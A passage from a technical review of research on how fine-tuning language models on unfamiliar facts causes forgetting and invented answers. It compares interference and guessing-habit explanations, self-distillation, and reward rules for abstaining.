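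Dang and colleagues tested whether the damage depends on a question's meaning or its wording. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people, then tested it on variants of those questions that asked about familiar people. The original question might ask whether someone's birth year is odd. A variant with similar words asks whether it is even, and a variant with the same meaning asks whether the year "can be classified under the category of odd values".

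| Test question compared with the training question | Average share of words in common | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 97% | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different wording | 52% | 5.9% |

Wording mattered much more than meaning. This weakens the case that a general guessing habit is the main cause of lost answers, because such a habit should apply however a question is phrased. It also offers a simpler explanation for some of the transfer to unseen relations, since those questions were all short and used the same instruction. A general habit might still account for the smaller loss that remained when the wording was quite different.

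### Attention to the name

Dang and colleagues attribute the losses to changes in the model's attention. To recall someone's university, the model has to use the person's name. As the share of unfamiliar facts grew, the model gave less weight to the name when it began its answer, and its accuracy fell. When they added a training penalty for changing the output of the attention layers, the model lost less accuracy on the affected kind of fact and on the real-world questions. This result supports their explanation more strongly than the correlation alone, but the penalty might also protect stored facts in other ways, because it limits how much the model changes.

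They then tuned the model only on unfamiliar facts before finishing with a batch of familiar ones, which made up 20% of the training data. Accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model tuned entirely on familiar facts. Shuffling the same familiar facts into the rest of the data helped less. As in Zheng and colleagues' retraining test, none of the added facts were about the people the model was tested on, so most of the lost answers must still have been in the weights.

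*How do language models learn facts?* looked for the same kind of disruption in a small Transformer and found that attention barely changed while accuracy collapsed. It also reproduced the collapse in a simple network that had no attention and only stored pairs of items, so it attributes the collapse to changes in the stored facts. In its experiments, replaying facts about the original people during tuning prevented only part of the accuracy loss.

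## The view that tuning overwrites part of what the model knew

Interference between new facts and old ones is a familiar problem in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one thing after another. Kaplan and colleagues argue that this interference is the main reason tuned models lose answers they used to give. On their account, ordinary forgetting can explain the loss without a habit of guessing.

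### Losses that track the learning of new facts

Kaplan and colleagues recreated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with the open models Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of fact: the country a place is in, capitals, the language of an artistic work, and its country of origin. They trained the models on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and measured forgetting on held-out HighlyKnown facts.

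In the larger models, as in the smallest, accuracy on the held-out facts fell only when the training set contained Unknown facts. It ended at 85–86%, compared with 95–97% after training on Known facts alone. This loss was slightly smaller than the 15 points in the smallest model.

Accuracy fell more on less secure facts. On MaybeKnown facts, it fell by about 21 points in the smallest model, from 64% to 43%, and by 18 to 19 points in the larger ones. WeaklyKnown facts showed the opposite pattern. The smallest model answered about 15% of them correctly before tuning and 14% after tuning on the mixture, but only 4–5% after tuning on HighlyKnown facts alone. New facts cannot have caused this loss, because it appeared only when they were absent, so interference is not the only way tuning can reduce accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on well-known facts strengthens a way of recalling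 that works only for such facts.

Besides training only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers, Kaplan and colleagues tried training smaller parts of each in the smallest model.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known training questions right | Held-out facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix | 0.5–0.6% | 91.2–94.4% | 90.1–92.7% |
| All attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
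| Feed-forward output matrices | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward input matrices | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, Known facts only | none in the set | 99.9% | 95.8% |

All the models except the last were trained on the same unfamiliar answers, but those that learned few of them forgot little. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how much new knowledge the model takes in, whichever weights it uses. They call the relationship monotone, which is only roughly true. Two of the models with a single trained attention matrix learned almost no new facts but scored 90.1% on the held-out facts, lower than the model that learned 8.6% of the new facts. These two models had also learned the question format least well.

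Larger models seem to need more of their weights frozen. Kaplan and colleagues report that their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models still learned enough new facts to cause forgetting when all the attention layers were trained. They prevented forgetting completely only when they trained a single attention matrix.

### Whether the model runs out of room

A model might also forget because it is full. Based on models trained on controlled sets of facts, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, because a later study estimated about 3.6.

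On these figures, Qwen 2.5-1.5B can hold at least 3 billion bits. Picking one of 200 countries takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so 8,000 new facts of that kind need roughly 61,000 bits. Even if the model were full and had to discard one old bit for each new one, it would lose about 0.002% of its contents. Recognising the new names takes more storage, but even ten times as many bits would be only 0.02%. This rough calculation assumes that tuning stores facts efficiently, which it may not, but lack of space alone is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 15 points.

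Kaplan and colleagues test the capacity explanation in another way. If new facts displace old ones because the model runs out of space, the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If interference is the cause instead, the damage should be greatest for old facts that resemble the new ones.

### How a new fact changes an old answer

Kaplan and colleagues explain why resemblance matters by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a simpler form of the lookup table that Geva and colleagues saw in feed-forward layers. The key to this memory is the vector that represents the subject of a question. *How do language models learn facts?* summarises how a Transformer forms and uses such keys. Attention in early layers gathers the pieces of a name at its last token, the feed-forward layers use the result to look up facts, and attention in later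 layers selects the fact that answers the question.

The memory is a matrix W that adds up one term for each stored fact:

W = Σₓ u₍ₓ₎ kₓᵀ

Here kₓ is the key for subject x, and u₍ₓ₎ is the vector for its answer. Each term is a rank-one matrix, which means that every entry is one number from the answer vector multiplied by one number from the key. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces this construction to work by Teuvo Kohonen in 1972. To answer a question about x, the model computes a score for each possible answer y,

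s(y, x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

and gives the answer with the highest score.

If all the keys were perpendicular, each would retrieve only its own answer, but a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) that random keys, which overlap slightly, allow far more facts, in proportion to the number of weights, which is a million for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. But because these keys overlap, each stored fact slightly affects the scores for other subjects.

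Tuning adds to the same matrix. One training step on a new subject n with answer a changes it by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_nᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step therefore raises the new answer and lowers the answers that the model had favoured. For an old subject h, the score of answer y changes by

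η u_y · (u_a − ū) × (k_n · k_h)

The first part, the answer side, determines which answers rise and fall. The second part, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the change reaches the old fact. For keys of length 1, the overlap is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

For example, suppose the answer vectors are (1, 0) for Italy and (0, 1) for Greece, and the memory contains one fact, that Milan is in Italy, under the key (1, 0). The invented town of Bergadena has the key (0.8, 0.6), so its overlap with Milan is 0.8. A place with a random code for a name has the key (0.28, 0.96), so its overlap is 0.28. A single training step then teaches the model that one of these new places is in Greece. We use η = 1, which is unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic short.

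Before training, Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, only because it resembles Milan. Converting the scores to probabilities gives 0.69 and 0.31, so u_a − ū is (−0.69, 0.69). Multiplying this by the overlap of 0.8 gives the change in Milan's scores, which fall by 0.55 for Italy and rise by 0.55 for Greece.

| Place | Training | Score for Italy | Score for Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | none | 1.00 | 0.00 |
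| Bergadena | on Bergadena | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Milan | on Bergadena | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Coded place | on the coded place | −0.29 | 0.57 |
| Milan | on the coded place | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The model learns the new fact in both cases, but only Bergadena makes it move Milan to Greece.

"Overwriting" is slightly misleading, because interference can make a fact unreachable without erasing it. After the step, the term that links Milan to Italy is still part of the sum, but the new term outweighs it, so the model gives the wrong answer. Subtracting the new term would bring the old answer back. The final batch of familiar facts that Dang and colleagues used also restored answers of kinds that the batch did not cover, which supports this possibility.

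With many new facts, the changes point towards different countries and partly cancel. Like the steps of a random walk, they still add up to a typical total that grows with the square root of their number. For M new facts, Kaplan and colleagues arrive at

P(forget h) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ), with S = M × (mean squared overlap with h)

where d is the number of dimensions, m is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival before tuning, and g is a function that falls as its input rises. More new facts, greater overlap and a higher learning rate should all increase forgetting, and a larger lead should reduce it. The larger losses on MaybeKnown facts fit this, since the model's lead on those facts was presumably small.

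The derivation simplifies learning to one small step per fact and keeps the keys fixed. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, although in the experiments thousands of places have the same country as their answer. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much they cause.

### Invented towns and random codes

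Kaplan and colleagues ran their comparison of name-like and coded places on Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They made the names by combining pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both conditions used the same kinds of questions and countries, and the number of places ranged from 1,000 to a million.

The model learned all the new facts in every condition. Name-like places caused losses of several points on held-out facts even in small numbers, and a million of them caused a loss of 39 points. Coded places caused losses of 0 to 4 points, regardless of their number. This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, because a million coded places also use capacity.

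Kaplan and colleagues also replaced the real countries in the answers with invented country names or random codes. With a million places, name-like places caused losses of 38 to 41 points whichever kind of answer they had, while coded places caused losses of about 4 points. The formula can accommodate this because, whatever the new answer is, a training step on Bergadena also makes Italy, the answer the model had favoured, less likely. This weakens the answer for Milan.

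They then created intermediate cases between names and codes by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random code. Before tuning, they measured how closely the base model's representation of each kind of place resembled its representations of real cities. They also trained a probe to estimate the probability that a name belongs to a city, and its estimates for real cities averaged 0.91. They then tuned the model on 10,000 places of each kind.

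| Kind of place | Similarity to real cities | Probe's estimate that it is a city | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses increase with a similarity that existed before tuning, so a peculiarity of the codes is unlikely to explain the difference. This is the paper's best evidence for interference.

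The evidence supports the general idea better than it supports the formula. If the measured similarities are used as the overlaps, S is about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000, for 10,000 name-like places, and about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000, for a million codes. The formula predicts that the million codes should do more harm, but they did less, about 4 points compared with 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues compare the four kinds of place only at equal numbers, where the predicted order is right. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the similarity of 0.45 mostly reflects something nearly all names have in common. A change along that common direction would also disturb the other new facts, so further training would tend to correct it. The derivation adds up single steps and leaves out these corrections.

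The experiment also bears on the finding by Dang and colleagues that damage spreads mainly between questions with similar wording. Kaplan and colleagues put both names and codes into the same question they used for real places, "Which country is X located in?" If similar wording around the name were enough to spread the damage, the codes should have done much more harm than they did. The pieces of the name itself seem to matter most, at least for this kind of question.

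### Learning new facts while holding the outputs in place

If interference causes the losses, a training method that limits it should let a model learn new facts and keep the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, which penalises a model when its outputs move away from those of an earlier copy. The method comes from image recognition. In *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), Li and Hoiem wanted to teach a network a new task without access to the images from its old one. They recorded the original network's responses to the new images and trained the network to keep giving those responses while it learned the new task.

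Kaplan and colleagues first train the model on Known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the question format. They save a copy as the teacher and continue training on the mixture of Known and Unknown facts with the loss

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ τ² KL(p_teacher ‖ p_θ)

L_task is the usual loss on the training answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are equal. The strength λ is 1. The temperature τ is 0.5, which sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

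The penalty applies to the new facts too, but the model can still learn them. With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the loss on a single answer token is lowest when the model gives the token a probability of (1 + p)/2, where p is the teacher's probability for it. If the teacher gives Greece 0.31 for Bergadena, training settles at about 0.66. Greece is then the model's most likely answer, as it would be for any value of p above zero. With τ = 0.5 the value is different but still at least one half. Ordinary training would keep raising the probability towards 1, and any extra increase for Bergadena also affects Milan.

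After self-distillation, the smallest model had learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts, almost as many as after ordinary tuning, and had lost about 2 points on the held-out facts instead of 15. Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with methods that restrict the weights instead of the outputs, each at its best setting.

| Method | What it restricts | New facts learned | Held-out facts right |
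|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | nothing | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | the size of the weights | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from a saved copy | all weight changes equally | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | changes to weights that matter for Known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | the form of the weight changes | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | changes to the outputs | 93.4% | 90.8% |

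Stronger restrictions on the weights protected more old facts only by keeping the model from learning new ones. In the two larger models, self-distillation kept accuracy on the held-out facts at around 95%, about 10 points higher than with ordinary tuning.

When Kaplan and colleagues used the untuned base model as the teacher, the student learned new facts more slowly and scored lowest on held-out facts, possibly because the penalty also held back its learning of the question format. Teachers saved later than the first epoch gave progressively less protection against forgetting, because they had already begun to forget.

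They also tried applying the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position. With the teacher's 76 most likely tokens, which together had over 90% of its probability, the loss was about 3 points on a set of 10,000 name-like places. With 76 random tokens, it was about 10 points, the same as without the penalty. Protection therefore depends on preserving the probabilities of plausible answers such as Italy and Greece, which is where the damage occurs according to the formula.

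To look for interference inside the model, Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the representation of each held-out place moved during tuning. They used one minus the cosine between its old and new vectors at the fourteenth of the model's 28 layers. In every condition, this distance rose to about 5% in the first epoch, while the model was learning the format. It then rose to about 11% with ordinary tuning on name-like places, but stayed near 5% in the two conditions with little forgetting, which were tuning on codes and self-distillation on name-like places.

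This measurement fits interference in general, but the formula does not predict it, because the derivation assumes that the keys stay still. The old places moved away from the new ones, although one might expect them to move closer if the model were starting to confuse the two. The distances among the old places changed as well. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as the new places forming clusters that push their neighbours aside. Palit and colleagues instead described a common shift, in which old facts barely changed position relative to one another, so the two groups may have observed different kinds of damage.

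### Whether a guessing habit could produce the same results

The small losses from coded places rule out a guessing habit that spreads to all questions and disrupts recall, but not narrower habits. The objections that follow are inferences from the results in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, which does not raise them.

The experiment did not count invented answers. A model trained on a million coded places might therefore have become much more likely to name a country for an obscure town it had never learned about, without any change in its score.

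A habit that depends on how familiar a name looks could produce the same gradient, even for lost answers. Training on names like Bergadena might teach the model to pick a country for any name that looks like a town's, without relying on what it remembers. Training on codes would teach the same habit for codes, which real town names don't resemble. The losses would then rise with the probe's estimate that a name belongs to a city, as they did. Interference is the simpler explanation, because the habit would have to override successful recall, but the gradient alone is consistent with both.

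Another possibility is that the model lost a useful clue rather than a stored fact. A model can often guess from a town's name that it is probably Italian, and a correct guess can pass the test for HighlyKnown. Kaplan and colleagues built their invented names from pieces of real ones and assigned the countries at random, so training taught the model that these pieces are poor evidence of the country. Training on random codes does not teach this, and training on names with some pieces replaced teaches it less. Some of the 39 points may therefore be correct guesses that the model stopped making. This still counts as interference in the formula, since the old and new names share the same weights, but fewer individual facts would have been at risk.

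Self-distillation does not settle the question either, because a penalty on changes to the model's outputs would limit a growing habit of guessing as well as interference. The penalty would also preserve any tendency to guess that the teacher already had, and this teacher had just been trained for one epoch on questions that all had answers.

The attempt by Gekhman and colleagues to teach abstention also doesn't settle whether a guessing habit or interference causes the damage. They replaced the answers to the Unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". Between early stopping and convergence, the share of all test questions that the model answered correctly fell from about 36% to 34%, compared with a fall from 43% to 39% with the original answers. We would expect a smaller fall if a guessing habit causes the damage, because the new labels no longer reward guessing. But the result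 also fits interference, because the model had one reply to learn instead of thousands of separate facts.

The smaller losses that Gekhman and colleagues found on kinds of question absent from training are harder to explain with the formula. When a model learns where a town is, the training step raises the score of one place and lowers the scores of others. It should barely change the scores of people's names, so the answer side is close to zero for a question about who founded a company. The model would give a wrong founder only if a place name's score overtook the right person's. The result with coded countries does not change this, because the answers were still countries, so training still lowered the scores of the countries the model had favoured.

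However, Gekhman and colleagues also trained on questions about spouses. Learning new spouses changes the scores the model gives to people's names, which could disturb its answers about founders and authors. Interference could therefore cause some damage to other kinds of fact. This damage should be weaker than the damage within the kind trained on, and the results showed that it was. If a model trained only on the locations of places began to name the wrong people as founders, changes to the scores of answers could not easily explain it, and a general change in behaviour would become more likely.

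### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment could separate the two explanations by teaching the same facts with and without practice in answering. Researchers would start with a model that answers questions about facts it knows and says "I don't know" to the rest, because a model that already answers every question can't start answering more often. They would then teach three copies 10,000 new places each. One copy would learn places with name-like labels from questions and answers, and another would learn places with coded labels in the same way. A third would learn the places with name-like labels from plain statements, such as "Bergadena is a town in Greece", without seeing any questions about them. A fourth copy, trained on questions about facts it already knew, would serve as a baseline.

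All the copies would then answer questions about real places they had known and invented places they had never seen, some with realistic names and some with codes for names. The explanations predict different results.

| Training | Known places lost, if interference is the cause | Countries invented for unseen places, if tuning teaches a general habit | The same, if the habit depends on how names look |
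|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about name-like places | many | more for names and codes | more for names only |
| Questions about coded places | few | more for names and codes | more for codes only |
| Statements about name-like places | many | little change | little change |

The copy trained on statements matters most. If it lost as many known places as the copy trained on questions but still said "I don't know" about unseen ones, lost and invented answers would have separate causes. If it lost few, practice in answering would be part of the cause of lost answers too, and interference between stored facts could not fully explain them. Statements might also encourage some invention, since they train the model to produce facts it could not have known, so comparing the two copies would be more informative than either result alone.

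Researchers would need to check that all the copies had learned their new places equally well, and to test the known places with both questions and unfinished statements, in case the change of format hid some of the damage. They could also separate real places whose names give away the country from the rest, for instance by asking people who have never heard of the places to guess. If the losses were confined to the easily guessed places, tuning would mostly have made the model worse at using names as clues. If the losses were as large for the other places, the model must have lost access to stored facts.

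## What a tuned model says when it never had the answer

When a model is asked for a fact it never learned, its answer depends on how it has learned to respond to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues studied this by changing only the target answers for unfamiliar training questions. Their tuned models tended to answer new unfamiliar questions the way they had been trained to answer the earlier ones.

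### One best guess for every unfamiliar question

A model has to learn each unfamiliar fact separately, but Kang and colleagues reason that it can still lower its loss on all the unfamiliar examples at once by learning the single response that suits them best on average:

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the training target for example i, and L is the loss. P assigns probabilities to the possible answers and is the same for every question. The hypothesis is that a model learns this "blind guess" during tuning and falls back on it when it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

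In supervised fine-tuning, a model that has to guess on unfamiliar examples minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples. Suppose each question has four options, and the target is B for half of the unfamiliar examples and C for the other half. A model that gives B and C a probability of one half each has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on each of these examples. A model that gives all four options a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. The model can halve its loss by learning only how often each answer occurs.

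Kang and colleagues tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For the first copy, the target answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, the targets for familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities approached a quarter for each letter, while the second copy's approached one half each for B and C, whichever letter was right.

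The second result shows that the fallback comes from the unfamiliar training questions. Half of the training questions were familiar and half unfamiliar, so B and C each made up 37.5% of all targets, and A and D 12.5% each. A model that had learned only the overall frequencies would have drifted towards those figures. The tuned model drifted towards the frequencies in the unfamiliar half instead, so it must have had some way of telling the two halves apart.

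The hypothesis has to be looser for open questions, because a model that ignored the question entirely would sometimes answer a request for a birthplace with the name of a film. The guess presumably depends on the kind of answer the question calls for, but not on the particular person or film. In the "Solo" example, for instance, the model always names some film when a question asks for one.

### Where the "I don't know" labels go

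To test open questions, Kang and colleagues used three versions of the training set from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The first gave the true answer to every question. The second gave true answers to the familiar questions and "I don't know" to the unfamiliar ones. The third had as many "I don't know" labels as the second but placed them at random.

The three models differed only in their training labels. As questions became less familiar, the first gave more wrong answers, the second said "I don't know" more often, and the third declined to answer at about the same rate. Kang and colleagues found the same fallback behaviour in a different base model, Mistral 7B.

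The random-label control shows that a model does not learn when to refuse just by seeing many refusals, as we would expect from Leo Gao's argument about demonstrators.

These experiments are good evidence that the answers attached to unfamiliar examples shape what a model does when it lacks an answer. They are weaker evidence that training on true but unfamiliar answers makes a model invent more than it otherwise would. Testing that would require a fourth model, tuned only on familiar questions with their true answers. This model might also answer everything, since none of its training examples would show a refusal. If it invented answers as often as the first model, the unfamiliar answers would not have increased invention, and the second model would show only that refusals can be taught.

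"Unfamiliar" here also covers a good deal of partial knowledge. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if the base model got more than six of 12 sampled answers wrong, so it could have been right five times. On MMLU, the cut-off was a loss of 0.36, so a question could count as unfamiliar even if the base model gave the right option a probability of almost 70%. Some of the wrong answers were therefore to questions that the base model could sometimes answer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes wholly unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones.

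### Rewards for abstaining

Kang and colleagues also compared two reward rules for reinforcement learning on the same two sets of questions. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

If a guess has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

| Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering | Better choice if abstaining scores −3 | Better choice if abstaining scores 0 |
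|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.00 | no difference | abstain |
| 25% | −1.75 | answer | abstain |
| 60% | 0.00 | answer | no difference |
| 90% | 1.50 | answer | answer |

Under the first rule, answering is better than abstaining if the guess has any chance of being right, and never worse. Under the second, abstaining is better when the chance of being right is below 0.6. On unfamiliar questions, models trained under the first rule increasingly guessed at random, while those trained under the second increasingly abstained.

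Kang and colleagues had tuned both models to abstain before this stage, 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% on TriviaQA, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces. The first rule therefore removed a behaviour learned by imitation. If the starting models already abstained mostly on unfamiliar questions, the second rule only had to preserve and sharpen that tendency.

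Nobody can check every claim in long answers during training, so developers often use a reward model, a second model that predicts how good an answer is. The reward model can make the same kind of error as the model it scores. When Kang and colleagues trained reward models on unfamiliar answers that were all correct, the reward models then predicted high rewards for other unfamiliar answers, including false ones.

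This is a practical danger when the training answers come from a model with more knowledge. Text from GPT-3.5 contains true claims that are unfamiliar to a reward model built on Llama 2 7B, and training on them teaches it to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Kang and colleagues instead trained a "conservative" reward model on Llama 2 7B's own answers. Those answers are mostly false where Llama 2 7B lacks knowledge, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

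They then used each reward model to train Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and plot summaries. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 47% of the facts in the biographies and 45% of those in the plot summaries were true. Training with the ordinary reward model raised these figures to 53% and 54%, and training with the conservative one raised them to 64% and 80%. The conservative model improved by leaving out false details rather than true ones. For example, when asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model said only that the show was a series of short films with puppets.

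### Whether reinforcement learning repairs what imitation causes

Schulman and Goldberg both expected reinforcement learning to help, because it scores the model's own answers instead of training it to copy someone better informed. But the results under the first reward rule show that reinforcement learning also teaches a model to guess if a refusal scores no better than an error.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics problems. They used a reward common in mathematics training, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the problems in one such set before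 training and 8% afterwards.

They repeated the training but replaced one problem in ten with an unanswerable one, for which they rewarded only a refusal. The same model then declined to answer 85% of the set. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after the ordinary training. But its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on one set of competition problems.

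The factual result is less informative than it looks. Nobody knows where all aliens are, just as nobody knows who will be Russia's president in 2080, so such questions are easier to recognise than questions that have answers the model doesn't know. Shi and colleagues also didn't test the models on factual questions that have answers, so a model that refused nearly all factual questions would have scored just as well.

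*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation and reinforcement learning more fairly. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's finished assistant, in several ways and tested each version on four sets of factual questions without access to documents. For one version, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target if none was right. The table shows averages over the four sets, and the remaining responses were refusals.

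| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Imitating true answers, or "I don't know" where all samples failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement: correct +1, anything else −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement: correct +1, abstaining 0, wrong −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training a model to imitate true answers raised its share of wrong answers by 22 percentage points. About 15 of those points arose because the model stopped refusing to answer, and about seven because it gave fewer correct answers. Reinforcement learning that scored refusals as errors also eliminated refusals, but it increased correct answers.

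Reinforcement learning with a neutral score for abstaining did better than imitation with "I don't know" labels. The two models declined about equally often, but the one trained with reinforcement learning gave 11 points more correct answers and 13 points fewer wrong ones, because it had learned better which questions to decline. One likely reason is that the labels record what the model knew before training, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring the model's current answers.

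This supports part of Schulman's claim, that reinforcement learning is good at teaching a model when to express uncertainty, but it doesn't show that imitation caused the original problem. Meta had already tuned the starting model, which gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions even with a prompt.

Even rewarding abstention as much as a correct answer does not necessarily make a model decline every question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model could have earned the full reward by always declining. But after training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, the model kept its confident correct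 answers because they earned the same reward as declining, and keeping them required less change to the model.

### Relabelling the facts a model lacks

Supervised fine-tuning can reduce wrong answers too if the refusals match the gaps in the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the Unknown half of a training set with refusals. The tuned model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% at convergence, and 61.8% of its answers were correct at both points. It therefore answered about 36% of all test questions correctly at early stopping and 34% at convergence.

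| Target for Unknown facts | Stage | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | Convergence | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At early stopping, relabelling cut wrong answers by about 35 percentage points and correct answers by about seven. Between early stopping and convergence, the model stopped answering another 3.1% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered stayed the same, so the extra refusals replaced correct answers about as often as if the model had picked them at random from the questions it had been answering.

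Wrong answers fell sharply, which fits the best-guess hypothesis, since "I don't know" was the only target for Unknown facts. Correct answers also declined less with longer training. This fits both a guessing habit and interference, because the new targets neither train the model to invent answers nor require it to store thousands of separate facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, training on an unfamiliar name hardly changes the weights once the model answers "I don't know".

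Interference could also explain the extra refusals. Training the model to say "I don't know" about an unfamiliar town makes it more likely to give the same reply about a familiar town with a similar name.

One way to separate the explanations would be to train a model to give the same false answer to every Unknown question of a certain kind, for example that every unfamiliar town is in Greece. The model would have only one reply to learn, as with "I don't know", but it would still be trained to answer confidently without knowledge. If it kept as many known facts as the relabelled model, relabelling probably works by reducing how much the model has to store. If it lost as many as the model trained on true answers, training to answer without knowledge would be the better explanation.

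### Training on things that do not exist

Relabelling requires developers to test each model's knowledge first. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, avoid this step by using terms that no model should know. To build their training set, HypoTermInstruct, they collected invented technical terms, checked that these were missing from three search engines and a large collection of pretraining text, and wrote questions that combine an invented term with a real one. The target answers explain the real term and state that the invented one does not appear to exist.

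They compared ordinary instruction data with a mixture of the same size in which these questions replaced about 13% of the examples. They repeated the comparison with 100 random training configurations for each of the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models, for a total of 800 runs.

The effect depended heavily on the model. On held-out questions about invented terms, Gemma 3 4B's median score rose by about 25 points, but Llama 3.1 8B's rose by only 0.2 points in the base version and 1.2 in the instruction-tuned version. The effect transferred only slightly to ordinary facts, where the median factual accuracy of generated biographies rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. MMLU scores fell by about 0.3 points, and safety scores fell by about two points in the base versions.

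In one example, a model trained with HypoTermInstruct and a control model both wrongly called the singer Liam Payne an actor. The control model then invented an acting career for him, while the HypoTermInstruct model stopped there. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the HypoTermInstruct model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But they chose this example from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score, and the average gain on biographies is much smaller.

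The targets also train a model to say that something does not exist, which is slightly different from admitting ignorance. That answer is correct for an invented technology, but it would be a new falsehood about a real but obscure sculptor. A model can also learn to spot terms that sound made up without learning which real facts it lacks.

### Internal signals for familiar names

Both kinds of abstention training work only if the model can tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) found signals inside Gemma 2 models that could serve this purpose. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into simpler components. Some components were active when the model recognised the name of a person, film, city or song, and others when it did not. Strengthening these components could make the chat model refuse questions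 about names it knew or invent details about names it didn't.

They had found the components in the base model, but the same components also controlled refusals in the tuned model. This suggests that the signal forms during pretraining and that tuning later connects it to the decision to answer, which is close to what Schulman assumed.

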